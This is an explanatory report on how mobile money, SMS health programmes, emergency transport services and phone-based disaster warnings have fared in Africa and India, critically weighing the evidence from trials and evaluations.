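Mobile money may help households escape poverty as well as get through a bad month. In their 2016 article, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty, meaning consumption of less than $1.25 per person a day. This is probably the most widely quoted number about mobile money.

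By 2014 almost every Kenyan household used M-Pesa, so there was no useful group of non-users left. Suri and Jack instead compared households according to how many agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010:

outcome in 2014 = a + b × extra agents nearby + characteristics of the household head + local area

The "local area" term limits the comparison to households in the same district-sized "location", which has about 3,000 households on average. This keeps M-Pesa from appearing beneficial just because fast-growing towns had more agents than poor rural areas elsewhere.

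This method works only if agents did not open mainly in places that were about to get richer. Suri and Jack argue that they did not, at least early on. Safaricom received a very large number of applications and did not track where its agents were, except in Nairobi, which the analysis leaves out. The growth in agents was also unrelated to households' earlier wealth, education or use of banks. Suri and Jack excluded agents who arrived after 2010, because by then companies may have been choosing locations more carefully.

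Each additional nearby agent was associated with an extreme poverty rate 0.7 percentage points lower. The 2014 study found that households outside Nairobi gained about 2.5 nearby agents on average, which implies a fall of about 1.8 points. Applying a fall of roughly that size to all of Kenya's households gives close to 194,000 households. MIT News accurately called the figure an extrapolation, since nobody observed those particular households leaving poverty.

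The gains were largest in households headed by women. Those that gained six nearby agents consumed 18.5% more per person in 2014 than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower. Suri and Jack also estimated that M-Pesa led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation. The evidence for this is weaker because the move into business is not statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, although the move out of farming still is.

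A bigger problem is that, in the article's own results, consumption in 2014 was higher where more agents had opened but had not grown faster there since 2008. The average estimate for growth was slightly negative and not statistically significant. For households headed by women it was positive, but the 18.5% advantage shrank to 8.5%. Households near the new agents may already have been better off in 2008, or M-Pesa may already have raised their consumption by then, since it was more than a year old at the time of the first survey. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

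By 2014, 35% of the original households outside Nairobi had also dropped out of the sample. The poverty results held up when Suri and Jack looked only at villages where fewer households had dropped out, and when they gave more weight to remaining households similar to those that had dropped out.

Bateman and colleagues reject the poverty claim altogether. Some of their objections are much better than others.

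Suri and Jack's study was not a randomised trial, but it compares households that gained more mobile money agents with those that gained few or none, so critics' objection that it has no control group is wrong as stated. Critics also reasonably worry that agents may have opened where customers were already richer, and the growth results make this harder to dismiss. Suri and Jack's checks reduce the risk but cannot rule it out, because shops within a local area tend to cluster around markets and main roads.

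Another objection is that small businesses often fail. Bateman and colleagues cite a Kenyan survey in which almost 46% of small firms closed within a year. But the 2014 survey measured household consumption at least four years after the agents arrived. If a woman opened a stall in 2010 and lost it in 2011, her household's later consumption would still count in the average, unless the household had left the sample.

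Their point about competition is more serious. A new stall may take customers from an existing one, leaving the community no richer. If both stallholders live near the same agents, the survey should pick up the loss as well as the gain. If the one losing customers lives further away, in an area with fewer agents, the comparison exaggerates M-Pesa's benefit. Scaling the result up to the whole country makes the error bigger.

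Bateman and colleagues are also right that relatives can help only if they have money to send, and that higher consumption can hide rising debt. Neither they nor Suri and Jack estimated M-Pesa's effect on debt, though Suri and Jack found that financial savings rose, but not significantly after correcting for multiple tests. The critics' complaint that Safaricom's profits flow to foreign shareholders is about who gains most from M-Pesa. It does not show that customers became poorer, since the survey measured their consumption after they had paid M-Pesa's fees.

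Suri and Jack do not appear to have published a reply to this critique. In an exchange with different critics, Jack, Suri and colleagues (2012) conceded that the poor had been slower than the rich to adopt M-Pesa, but said the data did not support the idea that it was hurting them. Based on the evidence since then, M-Pesa probably reduced poverty somewhat, especially in households headed by women, but the figure of 194,000 is far too precise for the data behind it.

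### Trials in Mozambique and Uganda

Randomised trials avoid the question of why agents opened where they did. For *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, Batista and Vicente (2023) took 102 rural areas of southern Mozambique that had never had mobile money and introduced it in half of them, chosen at random. The final version appeared in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

Families in the areas with mobile money received more money from relatives and were better off, particularly after setbacks. This supports the earlier finding from Kenya with a stronger method. More people also moved away, and those who stayed farmed less and invested less in farming. A job in the city is more attractive when it is easy to send money home. A government that judged the programme by farm output would call it a failure, even though families were better off.

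The results from northern Uganda are less encouraging and less clear. Wieser, Bruhn and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households*, randomly chose which rural areas would get an agent in 2017 and surveyed households the following year. Summaries of the trial differ on both its size and its results. One lists 329 areas with new agents and 329 without, and reports little effect. Another lists 168 with and 163 without, and reports that the agents made people more likely to send and receive money.

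The trial's registry entry, by Bruhn and Wieser (2019), uses the smaller numbers and reports large benefits in the more remote areas. Self-employment outside farming rose from 3.4% to 6.4%, and the share of households with very low food security fell from 62.9% to 47.2%. These would be impressive results for a single year, but the researchers' later summary, VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023), concludes that opening agents is not enough to get people to use mobile money. The cautious version therefore seems safer to rely on. The trial did not find that agents directly reduced income poverty.

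The programme in Mozambique added agents, but it also helped and paid people to open accounts, which may explain why more of them used the service. Another likely reason for the difference from Kenya is that an agent is useful only to people who have somebody to send them money. Many Kenyan families already had a relative earning wages in a city when M-Pesa arrived, but fewer families may have one in the poorest and most remote areas.

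### How much people use it now

There were 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts in 2025, according to Storchi, but customers used only 593 million of them, or 25.7%, in a typical month. The share used over three months was 38.7%. Some people have accounts with several providers, and others sign up and never come back, so the number of active accounts is a much better guide to how many people rely on the service.

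About $2.1 trillion moved through these accounts during the year, two-thirds of it in sub-Saharan Africa. This total counts the same money more than once. The 1,000-shilling gift from Nairobi in the earlier example would appear as a deposit, a transfer and a withdrawal, adding about 3,000 shillings to the total. Cash deposits and withdrawals make up 37% of the $2.1 trillion.

Cash is also why mobile money still needs so many agents. About 11 million were active each month in 2025, and they took in $430 billion in deposits over the year. But customers are starting to keep more of their money in electronic form. In December 2025 they withdrew 76 cents for every dollar of cash they deposited. Payments to shops grew by 42% over the year, to $155 billion.

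Mobile money can also be profitable with customers who spend little. Nearly 80% of the providers in Storchi's survey had positive operating earnings, with average revenue of $1.75 per active user a month. That is close to the total rural customers spend on their phones in the poorest areas that operators serve. Because mobile money accounts can collect such small sums, other companies can also use them to charge for services, including AI.

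### Loans, fraud, taxes and one dominant company

**Loans.** A provider can see how often customers receive money and how much they keep in their accounts, so it can offer loans to people with no formal credit history. In 2024, 32% of Kenyan adults borrowed through mobile money, and they made up 86% of everyone in the country who borrowed from a formal lender. Most loans are small and due within a month. M-Shwari, a bank account that works through M-Pesa, charged 7.5% for a 30-day loan in its early years. That is 75 cents on $10, or 90% a year for somebody who renews the loan every month.

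Bateman and colleagues blame easy loans for too much debt and gambling in Kenya. A person can borrow and place a bet within minutes on the same phone, so the danger is real. But the number of borrowers does not show how many are harmed. A $10 loan could pay for medicine or for a bet, and the harm depends on how often people borrow and whether they can repay.

**Fraud.** Some fraudsters pretend to have sent money by mistake and ask for it back. Others persuade an operator to move a victim's phone number to a new SIM card, which can give them access to the account. Some agents and employees also steal money. In a 2024 GSMA study, providers ranked identity fraud as the most common type, closely followed by tricks that get customers to hand over their PIN or send money themselves. M-Pesa now uses AI to flag transactions that are unusual for the customer. Pakistan has required agents to check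 fingerprints or other biometric data for over-the-counter transactions.

**Taxes.** Mobile money payments are easy to see, so governments that struggle to collect income tax are tempted to tax them. Ghana introduced a 1.5% tax on electronic transfers in May 2022, cut it to 1% in January 2023 and abolished it in April 2025. The tax was deeply unpopular. In surveys, people said they used mobile money less, split up their payments or switched to other methods. The tax raised far less than the government first hoped, but more than the lower targets it set later.

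Storchi concludes that governments should not tax mobile money transactions at all. The GSMA's members would benefit from that policy, and the evidence from Ghana is less clear than the report suggests. The total value of transactions kept rising while the tax was in force, although high inflation explains some of the increase. The fairness argument is stronger, because people with little money often make many small transfers to relatives, and the tax takes a share of each one even when nobody has earned anything. Even so, Mali introduced a 1% tax on withdrawals in 2025, and Senegal introduced a 0.5% tax on transfers.

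Safaricom's size helped M-Pesa get started, then made it hard for anyone else to compete, because a customer who switched to a smaller service would find fewer agents and fewer people to pay. By 2019 Safaricom was making a record annual profit of $620 million and accounted for about 40% of the total value of companies on Kenya's stock exchange. In 2018 Vodafone still owned 40% of Safaricom, the Kenyan government owned 35%, and mainly foreign investors owned the rest.

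Regulators can weaken this advantage by making services interoperable, so that customers of one provider can pay customers of another. They can also stop a provider from demanding that its agents work for nobody else. Safaricom opened its agent network to rivals in 2014, seven years after launch. A company that has to share its agents from the first day has less reason to spend money recruiting them, but if regulators wait too long to impose such rules, rivals may never catch up.

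Even in 2025, transfers between customers of the same provider were worth about five times as much as transfers between customers of different providers. Transfers between banks and mobile money accounts are growing faster, by more than a third in a year. In October 2025, the central bank shared by eight West African countries launched an instant payment system to connect banks and mobile money providers across the region. It expected at least 86 institutions to join.

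## Health information by phone

Health projects have sent advice to phones since the mid-2000s, but few have grown large. LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, counted only five message services for pregnant women and new mothers that had passed a million subscribers worldwide. Mobile money had hundreds of millions of users by then. Health services stayed smaller partly because their messages often had little effect, but even those that did well in trials struggled to find anyone who would keep paying for them.

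### Four ways to use a phone for health

**Reminders** prompt people to do something they have already agreed to do, such as take a pill or bring a child for a vaccine. If forgetting is the only obstacle, a one-line text message can be enough.

**Information messages** are meant to change what people do by changing what they know. For example, a pregnant woman gives her due date when she signs up, and the service sends advice for each stage of pregnancy and the baby's first months. For this to improve anyone's health, she has to get the message, understand it, believe it even if her mother-in-law disagrees, and find the clinic open when she follows the advice.

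**Hotlines** connect callers to a nurse or doctor, who asks about symptoms and advises them to stay at home, visit a clinic or go to hospital. A 2026 review, *Cost and Cost-Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions to Promote Uptake of Antenatal Care*, describes one in Malawi, Chipatala cha pa Foni, which is free to call and also sends tips and reminders. Hotlines can address a caller's own problem, but they need staff, and a nurse who spends ten minutes on each call can take at most 48 in an eight-hour shift. Hotlines are also hard to test in a randomised trial, because people in the control group can call a national number if they hear about it.

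**Tools for community health workers** help people with a little medical training who visit families at home. An app can take them through a protocol question by question, flag danger signs and send a report to the clinic. The same review covers ReMiND, an Indian project whose app helped these workers keep track of pregnancies, and mCARE in Bangladesh, which also reminded workers about home visits and sent texts to the women. Other tools track stock. In SMS for Life in Tanzania, 129 health facilities reported their stocks of malaria drugs by text every week. The share that had run out of at least one type fell from 78% to 26% in 21 weeks, although the project had no comparison group.

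### Text messages for HIV patients

Antiretroviral drugs control HIV only if patients take nearly every dose for the rest of their lives, which makes them a good test of reminders. *Effects of a mobile phone short message service on antiretroviral treatment adherence* (Lester, Ritvo and colleagues, 2010) describes WelTel, a trial of 538 adults who were starting treatment at three Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 273 to weekly texts and 265 to normal care.

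Every Monday a nurse or clinical officer texted the first group "Mambo?", Swahili for "How are you?". Patients had 48 hours to reply "Sawa" (fine) or "Shida" (problem). The clinic then called everyone who reported a problem or had not replied.

A year later, 62% of the patients who got texts had reported taking more than 95% of their pills, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Blood tests showed the drugs were suppressing the virus in 57% of the text group and 48% of the comparison group.

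The evidence that texts helped patients take their pills is weaker than it looks. Lester and colleagues counted patients with missing data as failures, and more of the comparison group had missing data. Among patients who answered the question at both follow-up visits, 91% of each group said they had taken their pills. The blood tests are better evidence because patients cannot exaggerate them. Among those tested, 75% of the texted group had a suppressed virus, against 66% of the comparison group. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The best estimate is that 11 patients must be texted for one more to have a suppressed virus, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 227.

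A second Kenyan trial, by Pop-Eleches and colleagues (2011), used reminders that patients could not answer. The researchers gave 431 adults who had recently started treatment phones and pill bottles that recorded each opening. Some patients got a short text ("This is your reminder") and others a longer, encouraging one, either daily or weekly. According to *mHealth in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review, 53% of patients who got weekly texts took at least 90% of their doses over 48 weeks, compared with 40% of those who got none. Daily texts had no effect, perhaps because people stop noticing a message that comes every day.

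This result is also fairly fragile. *Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents*, a review of trials, shows that it appears only when the short and long weekly texts are combined. The researchers did not measure the virus in patients' blood, and aidsmap's *Weekly text messages improve HIV drug adherence in Kenya* points out that the texts may only have made people better at using the bottle.

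In Cameroon, texts made no clear difference to whether patients took their medication. In *The Cameroon Mobile Phone SMS (CAMPS) Trial*, Mbuagbaw, Thabane and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 200 patients at a hospital in Yaoundé to normal care or weekly texts. The texts reminded patients how much their families needed them and gave a number to call for help. After six months, the two groups were equally likely to report missing no doses and had collected almost the same number of refills.

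| Trial | Patients | Weekly message | What happened if a patient did not reply | Result (texts against no texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues, Kenya | 538, starting treatment | "How are you?" | The clinic rang | Virus suppressed: 57% against 48% |
| Pop-Eleches and colleagues, Kenya | 431, recently started | Reminder | Patients could not reply | Took at least 90% of doses: 53% against 40% |
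| Mbuagbaw and colleagues, Cameroon | 200, typically treated for about two years | Encouragement and a phone number | Nothing | Took over 95% of doses: 71% against 67% |

### Why a question might work better than advice

A text reminder to take medicine helps only patients who forget. It doesn't help a patient who has stopped because the pills make her vomit, and the clinic won't find out that she has stopped. When a nurse texts to ask how she is, she can report the problem, and the nurse can tell her what to do or bring her in. If she doesn't reply, the clinic knows to call her.

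van der Kop, Karanja and colleagues (2012), in *In-Depth Analysis of Patient-Clinician Cell Phone Communication*, studied what the WelTel patients wrote back. Only 3% of the weekly messages led to a "problem" reply, but about half the patients reported a problem at least once. Most of the problems were medical, such as stomach pain, coughs and rashes. Others were lost pills, missed appointments and domestic abuse. Patients also said that the texts made them feel that "someone cares". When violence after Kenya's 2007 election drove people from their homes, some patients used their phones to ask clinic staff where they could safely get more drugs.

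The three HIV trials do not prove that replies made the difference. In the second Kenyan trial, weekly reminders seem to have worked without them. The Cameroonian trial was also half as long, enrolled patients who were already used to their treatment, and was too small to detect anything less than a very large effect. Asking patients how they are seems promising, but only one good trial supports it.

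It also takes more work than Lester and colleagues suggest. They estimated that one nurse could look after 1,000 patients and ring only 33 a week, the number likely to report a problem. But the clinic was also supposed to ring patients who did not reply, and almost a third of messages went unanswered. For 1,000 patients, this adds roughly 315 calls a week, bringing the total to about 350. Many of these calls could be avoided if replying were free. The trial did not give patients airtime, and about half of them ran out of credit at least once when a reply was due. AI could take over some of this texting and sorting.

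### Recorded calls and texts for mothers

Kilkari, in India, is the largest service of this kind. It calls families once a week, up to 72 times, from the second trimester of pregnancy until the child's first birthday. Each call is a recording of about 77 seconds from a character called Dr Anita, so mothers do not need to be able to read. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, developed Kilkari and handed it to India's health ministry in April 2019, by which time it had reached 10 million subscribers in 13 states.

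LeFevre and colleagues tested Kilkari on 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh, of whom 2,695 got the calls. The main goal was to get more mothers to feed their babies only breast milk for six months. By a strict definition that ruled out even water, 10.8% of mothers in the Kilkari group did so, compared with 10.4% of the others, which is effectively no difference.

The calls did seem to affect contraception. In the Kilkari group, 33.7% of women had used a reversible modern method such as condoms since the birth, compared with 30.0% of women in the other group, and slightly fewer couples had chosen sterilisation. But about 69% of both groups were using some family planning at the end of the trial, so the calls probably changed which method couples used more than whether they used one. Family planning took up more of the recordings than any other topic. Husbands may also have heard the calls,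 since about half of the women shared a phone.

Slightly more children in the Kilkari group had the vaccines due at ten weeks (74.8% against 72.0%), but the groups did not clearly differ in full vaccination at 12 months. The trial measured dozens of outcomes, so a small difference in one could easily be due to chance.

Many women stopped getting the calls because 44% of those in the trial changed their SIM card before it ended. Reaching the poorest subscribers took seven attempts on average, compared with four for better-off ones. The trial also left out women with no access to a phone. In rural Madhya Pradesh in 2015, only 19% of women had a phone they could use themselves. Services delivered by phone will tend to miss some of the people who need them most.

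A Kenyan service called PROMPTS has better results. It texts women advice and appointment reminders, and they can text questions to a helpdesk. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* describes a randomised trial in 40 health facilities, when the service already had over 750,000 users. Women at the facilities that offered it were 17% more likely to make the recommended number of visits after giving birth, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*. They also took better care of their newborns, for example by consistently putting them to sleep on their backs. The trial tested the advice, reminders and helpdesk together, so it cannot show which of them caused the improvements.

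### Are reminders the only proven benefit?

Jenny Aker, the economist who studied grain prices in Niger, sees little evidence that paid health or farming apps help people in Africa, according to *Africa is a wide open market for smartphone firms* (Kokutse and Thompson, 2024). She said the only benefits came from reminders to take medicine or get vaccinated.

The trials mostly support her, though "proven" is a strong word even for reminders. Weekly texts seem to have helped HIV patients in Kenya but not in Cameroon. *Barriers and facilitators for interventions to improve ART adherence*, a systematic review, reports that a smaller trial of 108 patients in Botswana also found no clear effect on their health. For vaccines, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Childhood Immunization in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2025) concludes from randomised trials that phone reminders "may improve"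 complete and timely vaccination, but possibly less where people are poorly connected.

Much of the research also comes from richer countries. Another systematic review, *SMS-based interventions for improving child and adolescent vaccine coverage and timeliness*, found 30 trials. Of these, 19 were in high-income countries, including 16 in the United States, where a parent who gets a reminder can usually count on the clinic having the vaccine.

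PROMPTS is the best evidence that Aker's view is too narrow, because it taught people how a baby should sleep, which an appointment reminder does not do. The trial's results came out after she spoke. Kilkari is much weaker evidence against her view, since it missed its main goal. Overall, she seems right about recorded or one-way advice but too pessimistic about services that also let people ask questions.

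### Why so few pilots became national services

Patel, Kessler and colleagues (2017) noted in *Economic evaluation of mobile phone text message interventions to improve adherence* that several types of text reminder had succeeded in randomised trials but that nobody had introduced them on a large scale.

Uganda became the best-known example of the problem. Donors and charities had started so many small projects there that the projects overlapped, and about 23 of the 36 under way in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage. In January 2012 the health ministry ordered a halt to new digital health projects until it had approved them. It wanted projects to work with each other and with the government's systems. The halt could stop duplication, but it provided no money to expand the projects that worked.

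A donor's grant usually lasts a few years and pays for something new. When it ends, the health ministry inherits software it did not choose and a bill it has not budgeted for. Clinic staff may also be glad to see the project end if it made them record the same patient in a paper register and two apps.

Many projects had no link to patients' health records, so they could not tell who had already had a vaccine or lost a baby. WelTel's clinics kept their message logs by hand, and sent 49 "How are you?" texts to the phones of patients who had died.

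Texting a whole country is expensive, even though each message is cheap. WelTel paid about five cents a text, or $2.60 per patient for a year of weekly messages. At that price, texting a million people weekly would cost $2.6 million a year, not including staff. An Iraqi project in the 2026 cost review paid 2.25 cents a text, which would bring the yearly total to over $1 million.

Shortages at clinics were another obstacle. During the last two months of the Cameroonian trial, the hospital often ran out of drugs.

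Mobile money services such as M-Pesa grew more easily because their fees gave operators and agents a reason to find more customers. Free health advice for pregnant women brings in no fees, so more users mean a bigger bill for the health service. If the advice works, the woman and her baby benefit and the health service may save money, but the phone company gets none of the savings.

An operator can still earn money by selling texts in bulk to a ministry or charity, but its income then depends on their budgets. Charging patients would exclude the poorest, and the Indian farming service that sold advice by text found very few buyers. So a national phone-based health information service generally needs a government willing to pay for it.

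### MomConnect, the exception

South Africa's health department launched MomConnect in August 2014. Staff at public clinics sign women up at their first antenatal visit, and the women then get free messages by text or WhatsApp. They can also send questions to a helpdesk, which answers common ones automatically and passes the rest to staff. By 2026 MomConnect had reached more than 5.2 million mothers, according to ITU's *MomConnect*, an entry by Reach Digital Health, the non-profit that built the service with the department.

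MomConnect avoided several of the usual problems. The government owned it from the start, and signing women up became part of the clinics' normal work, which also gave the health department a digital record of pregnancies. Donors contributed money, and mobile operators helped. But South Africa is an upper-middle-income country with far more to spend on health than Uganda or Malawi.

Nobody has shown convincingly that MomConnect improves health. The South African National Department of Health's *What is MomConnect?* reports that 96% of mothers surveyed had at least four antenatal visits, compared with 76% in a 2016 national survey. But women join MomConnect at an antenatal visit, so the first figure leaves out those who never go to a clinic. The two surveys were also years apart.

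The 96% comes from a randomised trial, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. *MomConnect* (Kastrau, Symington and colleagues, 2024) compared only different types of message among women who all used the service. Richer information did not lead to more antenatal visits or vaccinations than simple appointment reminders. Kastrau and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about the effect of MomConnect itself.

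Their trial did find that the type of phone matters. Women who got the information by text knew slightly less about maternal and infant health than women who got it on WhatsApp, and sent the service 67 fewer messages on average. Kastrau and colleagues recommended the WhatsApp version, with some hesitation. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, paid for the study.

Relying on WhatsApp also gives a private company some control over a public service. For years, WhatsApp's rules allowed MomConnect to start a conversation only once a week, with an appointment reminder. Until WhatsApp changed those rules, the department had to wait for a mother to reply before sending fuller health advice.

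MomConnect is still running, but it is unclear how many women use it regularly. The ITU entry gives 280,000 monthly active users, while *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026), a conference abstract from Reach, gives 422,000. The lower figure is probably more recent, because the higher one also appears on an older Reach Digital Health page, from when the service had reached 4.7 million people. AI now helps answer questions sent to the helpdesk.

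Maintenance costs about 38 cents per user a year. Reach is gradually handing the technology over to the health department, and the national treasury is meant to take over the funding. Twelve years after the launch, private donors still pay part of the cost.

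## Calling for help and receiving warnings

Getting an injured person or a woman in obstructed labour to treatment takes five steps, and a phone helps much more with the early steps than with the last.

1. Somebody has to raise the alarm. A phone does most of this, provided that there is a signal and that somebody answers.
2. The dispatcher has to work out where the caller is. A mast gives only a phone's rough position and many villages have no street names, so dispatchers often have to ask for landmarks.
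3. The dispatcher has to find a vehicle. Phones make it easy to check which drivers are free, but there must be a working vehicle nearby.
4. Somebody has to pay for the journey. Mobile money can reach a driver in seconds if there is a budget for it.
5. The patient has to reach a hospital that can treat her. A dispatcher can ring ahead to check that there is a surgeon, but cannot provide one.

*Status of post-crash response systems and policy indicators* (Sako, Chomi and colleagues, 2026) analysed what African governments told the World Health Organization (WHO) about emergency numbers, ambulances and emergency care. All 37 countries that answered the question about emergency numbers had one, but only 12 had a single number that covered the whole country. Of 45 countries, 11 said their ambulance system covered more than a quarter of the population, 12 said it covered less, and 22 did not know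 or had no data. Only Algeria and Burundi reported enough emergency care in both towns and rural areas.

### Paying local drivers in Tanzania

Tanzania's m-mama is the best-known attempt to cover all five steps. The government developed it from a project that began in 2013, working with the Vodafone Foundation and two non-profits, Touch Foundation and Pathfinder International.

*Community-based transport system in Shinyanga, Tanzania* (Munishi, Mateshi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works. A caller can ring a free number at any hour. The dispatcher, usually a nurse or nursing assistant with three days of extra training, asks set questions and enters the answers on a tablet. After about two minutes, an app shows whether the woman needs to be moved and which drivers are closest. If no ambulance is free, the dispatcher sends a local driver who has signed up to help. The driver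 gets about 1,000 Tanzanian shillings (43 cents) per kilometre by mobile money after the journey.

Munishi and colleagues compared costs in Shinyanga, a mostly rural region of 1.9 million people, in the year to June 2021:

| | Journeys | Total cost | Cost per journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | 298 | $140,715 | $472 |
| Local drivers | 691 | $27,862 | $40 |
| Both together | 989 | $168,578 | $170 |

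Munishi and colleagues conclude that m-mama, at $170 per journey, is much more cost-effective than ambulances alone, at $472. The local drivers were clearly cheap, but the comparison makes ambulances look less cost-effective than they are. Shinyanga's 19 ambulances made an average of only 16 of these journeys each, so their costs were spread over very few patients. In the region's main town, four ambulances made 117 journeys at about $85 each, while in Kahama two made 23 at almost $1,400 each. The figures also leave out dispatcher training and some other running costs, which the researchers assumed would be the same without the local drivers.

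Donors paid most of the transport costs at first, and the government took over all of them in January 2021. A year later, Njiro, Ngowi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards sustainable emergence transportation system for maternal and new born*, interviewed 80 people involved in m-mama, mainly in two of the region's districts. Health workers said donors had paid drivers on the spot, but drivers now had to wait for government funds to reach the health facility. Many drivers had quit. Mobile money could speed up only the final payment, after the funds had reached the facility. Other problems had little to do with phones. One car got stuck on a bad road and delayed a patient for about eight hours, and some villagers had never been given the free number.

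Tanzania began rolling out m-mama nationally in 2022 anyway. It has now provided more than 218,000 journeys in Tanzania and Lesotho, according to Vodafone Foundation's *m-mama*. It costs Lesotho's government $120,000 a year, less than the cost of one ambulance, according to Vodafone.

### How many deaths did m-mama prevent?

m-mama probably saves lives, but the published estimates vary too much to say how many. World Economic Forum's *This tech tool is saving mothers' lives in Tanzania* credits a pilot with a 38% fall in maternal deaths. USAID's *Mobilizing Maternal Health* (2019) gives 27% over three years for the earlier project, which the US aid agency helped fund.

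Maternal deaths in Shinyanga fell 75%, from 60 in 2015 to 15 in 2021, according to an evaluation by researchers at Muhimbili University in Dar es Salaam. The two published studies of Shinyanga also have co-authors from Touch Foundation and the Tanzanian government, both of which helped run m-mama.

The 75% figure comes only from comparing the region with its own past. Over the same years, the programme also trained health workers, equipped clinics and encouraged women to seek care sooner, so transport cannot account for the whole fall. The recorded number of deaths also looks much too low. Njiro and colleagues cite a rate of 446 maternal deaths per 100,000 births in Shinyanga in 2015. With the region's roughly 92,000 births a year, that would mean about 410 deaths, not 60. If most deaths went unrecorded, a fall in the recorded number is weak evidence that fewer women died.

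Vodafone Foundation's *150,000th m-mama emergency transportation takes place in Tanzania* (2025) lists m-mama among the factors behind an 80% fall in Tanzania's maternal death rate, to 104 per 100,000 births. But that rate covers the seven years before a 2022 survey, according to Tanzania National Bureau of Statistics' *Maternal Mortality*, so almost all of those births came before the national rollout. The survey's method of measuring maternal deaths has also changed, according to PATH, a global health non-profit. Census figures show a smaller fall, from 432 per 100,000 births in 2012 to 194 in 2022.

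The same Vodafone Foundation article cites a study by Tanzania's National Institute for Medical Research, which found that m-mama reduced maternal deaths by 15%. This is the most believable of the estimates. The foundation reports that 58% of mothers transported in Tanzania had emergency caesareans, so many were probably in real danger. But its claim of more than 8,800 lives saved, or one for every 25 journeys, depends on an estimate of how many mothers and babies would have died without the ride.

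### Ambulances by subscription in Kenya

In Kenya, a private company tried to fix the third and fourth steps. Caitlin Dolkart and Maria Rabinovich founded Flare, later called Rescue.co, because ambulances in Nairobi were hard to find. Dolkart says the city had more ambulances per head than London, but that most belonged to separate small owners (Clark, *Building Kenya's 'Uber for ambulances'*). The company owns no ambulances. It takes calls and sends the nearest vehicle from a network of more than 800, according to Capital FM's *Rescue.co Cuts Emergency Response Time to as Little as Two Minutes*.

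Customers pay about $32 a year, or $103 for a family of four, so nobody has to discuss money during an emergency. This works like insurance, because few subscribers need an ambulance in any given year. The service has over two million subscribers, some of them signed up by their employers. Dolkart says an ambulance used to take up to three hours and now takes 15 minutes. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the longest past waits with what is presumably a typical wait today.

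People without a subscription can have much more trouble getting an ambulance. *Pay or perish* (Githinji, 2026) describes a motorcycle taxi rider who bled to death after a crash in Nairobi. When his colleagues called for an ambulance, one service asked for payment first. Kenya's auditor general found that 92 of 269 ambulances sampled in 16 counties were out of service. Nairobi's county government had three working ambulances for almost five million people. Even patients who reach a hospital may not get emergency care, because only 3 of the 33 sampled Level 4 hospitals, the tier below the large referral hospitals, had a working emergency department.

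### Emergency numbers that nobody answers

Kenya has long had an emergency number, 999, but police answer it and cannot send medical help, according to the MIT Alumni Association's *What If You Fell Ill and Couldn’t Call an Ambulance?*. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that after the police relaunched the service, the call centre received calls from all over the country but could help only people in Nairobi. Most of its handsets could not show the caller's number, so it was hard to call back if the line dropped.

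A hotline for victims of sexual violence in Wajir, in northern Kenya, failed more completely. It opened in 2015 with British aid money, and charities later handed it to the county government. Pulitzer Center's *No Answer* (2019) describes how reporters called it on six consecutive days in May 2018 and got through only on the last day. The line had been down for two months. Mercy Corps, one of the charities, said a payment had been missed because government funds were slow to arrive.

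The reporters asked ten residents of the town and several local police officers about the hotline, and none had heard of it. Mercy Corps nevertheless cited police records in which rape convictions rose from zero in 2014 to 31 in 2017 and had "been attributed to the hotline". A paralegal who followed such cases knew of none that had started with a call to the hotline.

Kenya tried again on 5 August 2026, when it launched a free national medical number, 922, with a dispatch centre in Nairobi. The government has promised to pay for the ambulance and the first 24 hours of treatment, even for people not registered with the public health insurer, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Launches the SHA 922 Lifeline Mobile Service and National Ambulance Centre* (2026).

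In principle, this addresses payment as well as the call. Officials expected it to cost 600 million to 1.2 billion Kenyan shillings a year (Kahenda, 2026, *Struggle for ambulances leaves lives at risk*). That is 11 to 22 shillings (less than 20 US cents) for each of Kenya's roughly 55 million people. But three weeks before the launch, only 113 ambulances had registered to take part, or about one for every 490,000 people.

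### Sending a warning to every phone near a mast

Phones can also bring warnings of floods, cyclones and other dangers. Ordinary texts are badly suited to evacuation orders, which have to reach everybody in the area within minutes. Routine messages, such as the AI weather forecasts now sent to some farmers, can still be useful when they arrive hours late.

To send a bulk text, an operator has to send a separate message to each number on a list. An operator sending 500 texts a second would need more than an hour to reach two million phones, and the network may already be congested with people calling their families. The list can also miss visitors, unless the operator first checks which phones are using the local masts.

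Cell broadcast works more like a radio station. A disaster agency writes a warning and marks the area in danger. Each operator sends the warning to its masts in that area, which transmit it on a channel that compatible phones monitor all the time. One transmission reaches every such phone in range within seconds, whether there are ten or ten thousand. The operator doesn't need anyone's phone number, and the phone can sound a loud alarm even if its owner has no credit or data.

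Texts still have some advantages over cell broadcasts. They work on practically any phone, and the network can hold them until a phone is switched on. Some older phones cannot receive cell broadcasts, or receive them only if the owner changes a setting. The sender also gets no confirmation that anybody saw the warning, so radio and sirens remain useful.

In 2022 the UN launched Early Warnings for All, which aims to protect everyone with an early warning system by 2027. By November 2025, 119 countries, or 60%, reported having a system that covered several kinds of hazard, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025*. Only 43% of small island developing states did. In Africa, the number rose from 14 countries in 2015 to 41 in 2026, according to PreventionWeb, a UN disaster-risk website.

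Mobile networks cover 98.9% of the world's population, but around 140 countries have no "inclusive mobile early warning system", according to ITU's *Early Warnings for All* (2026). There are 119 countries with a warning system, and if both counts are right, at least half of them cannot reliably send warnings to everyone's phone. The UN has a year left to meet its target and will almost certainly miss it.

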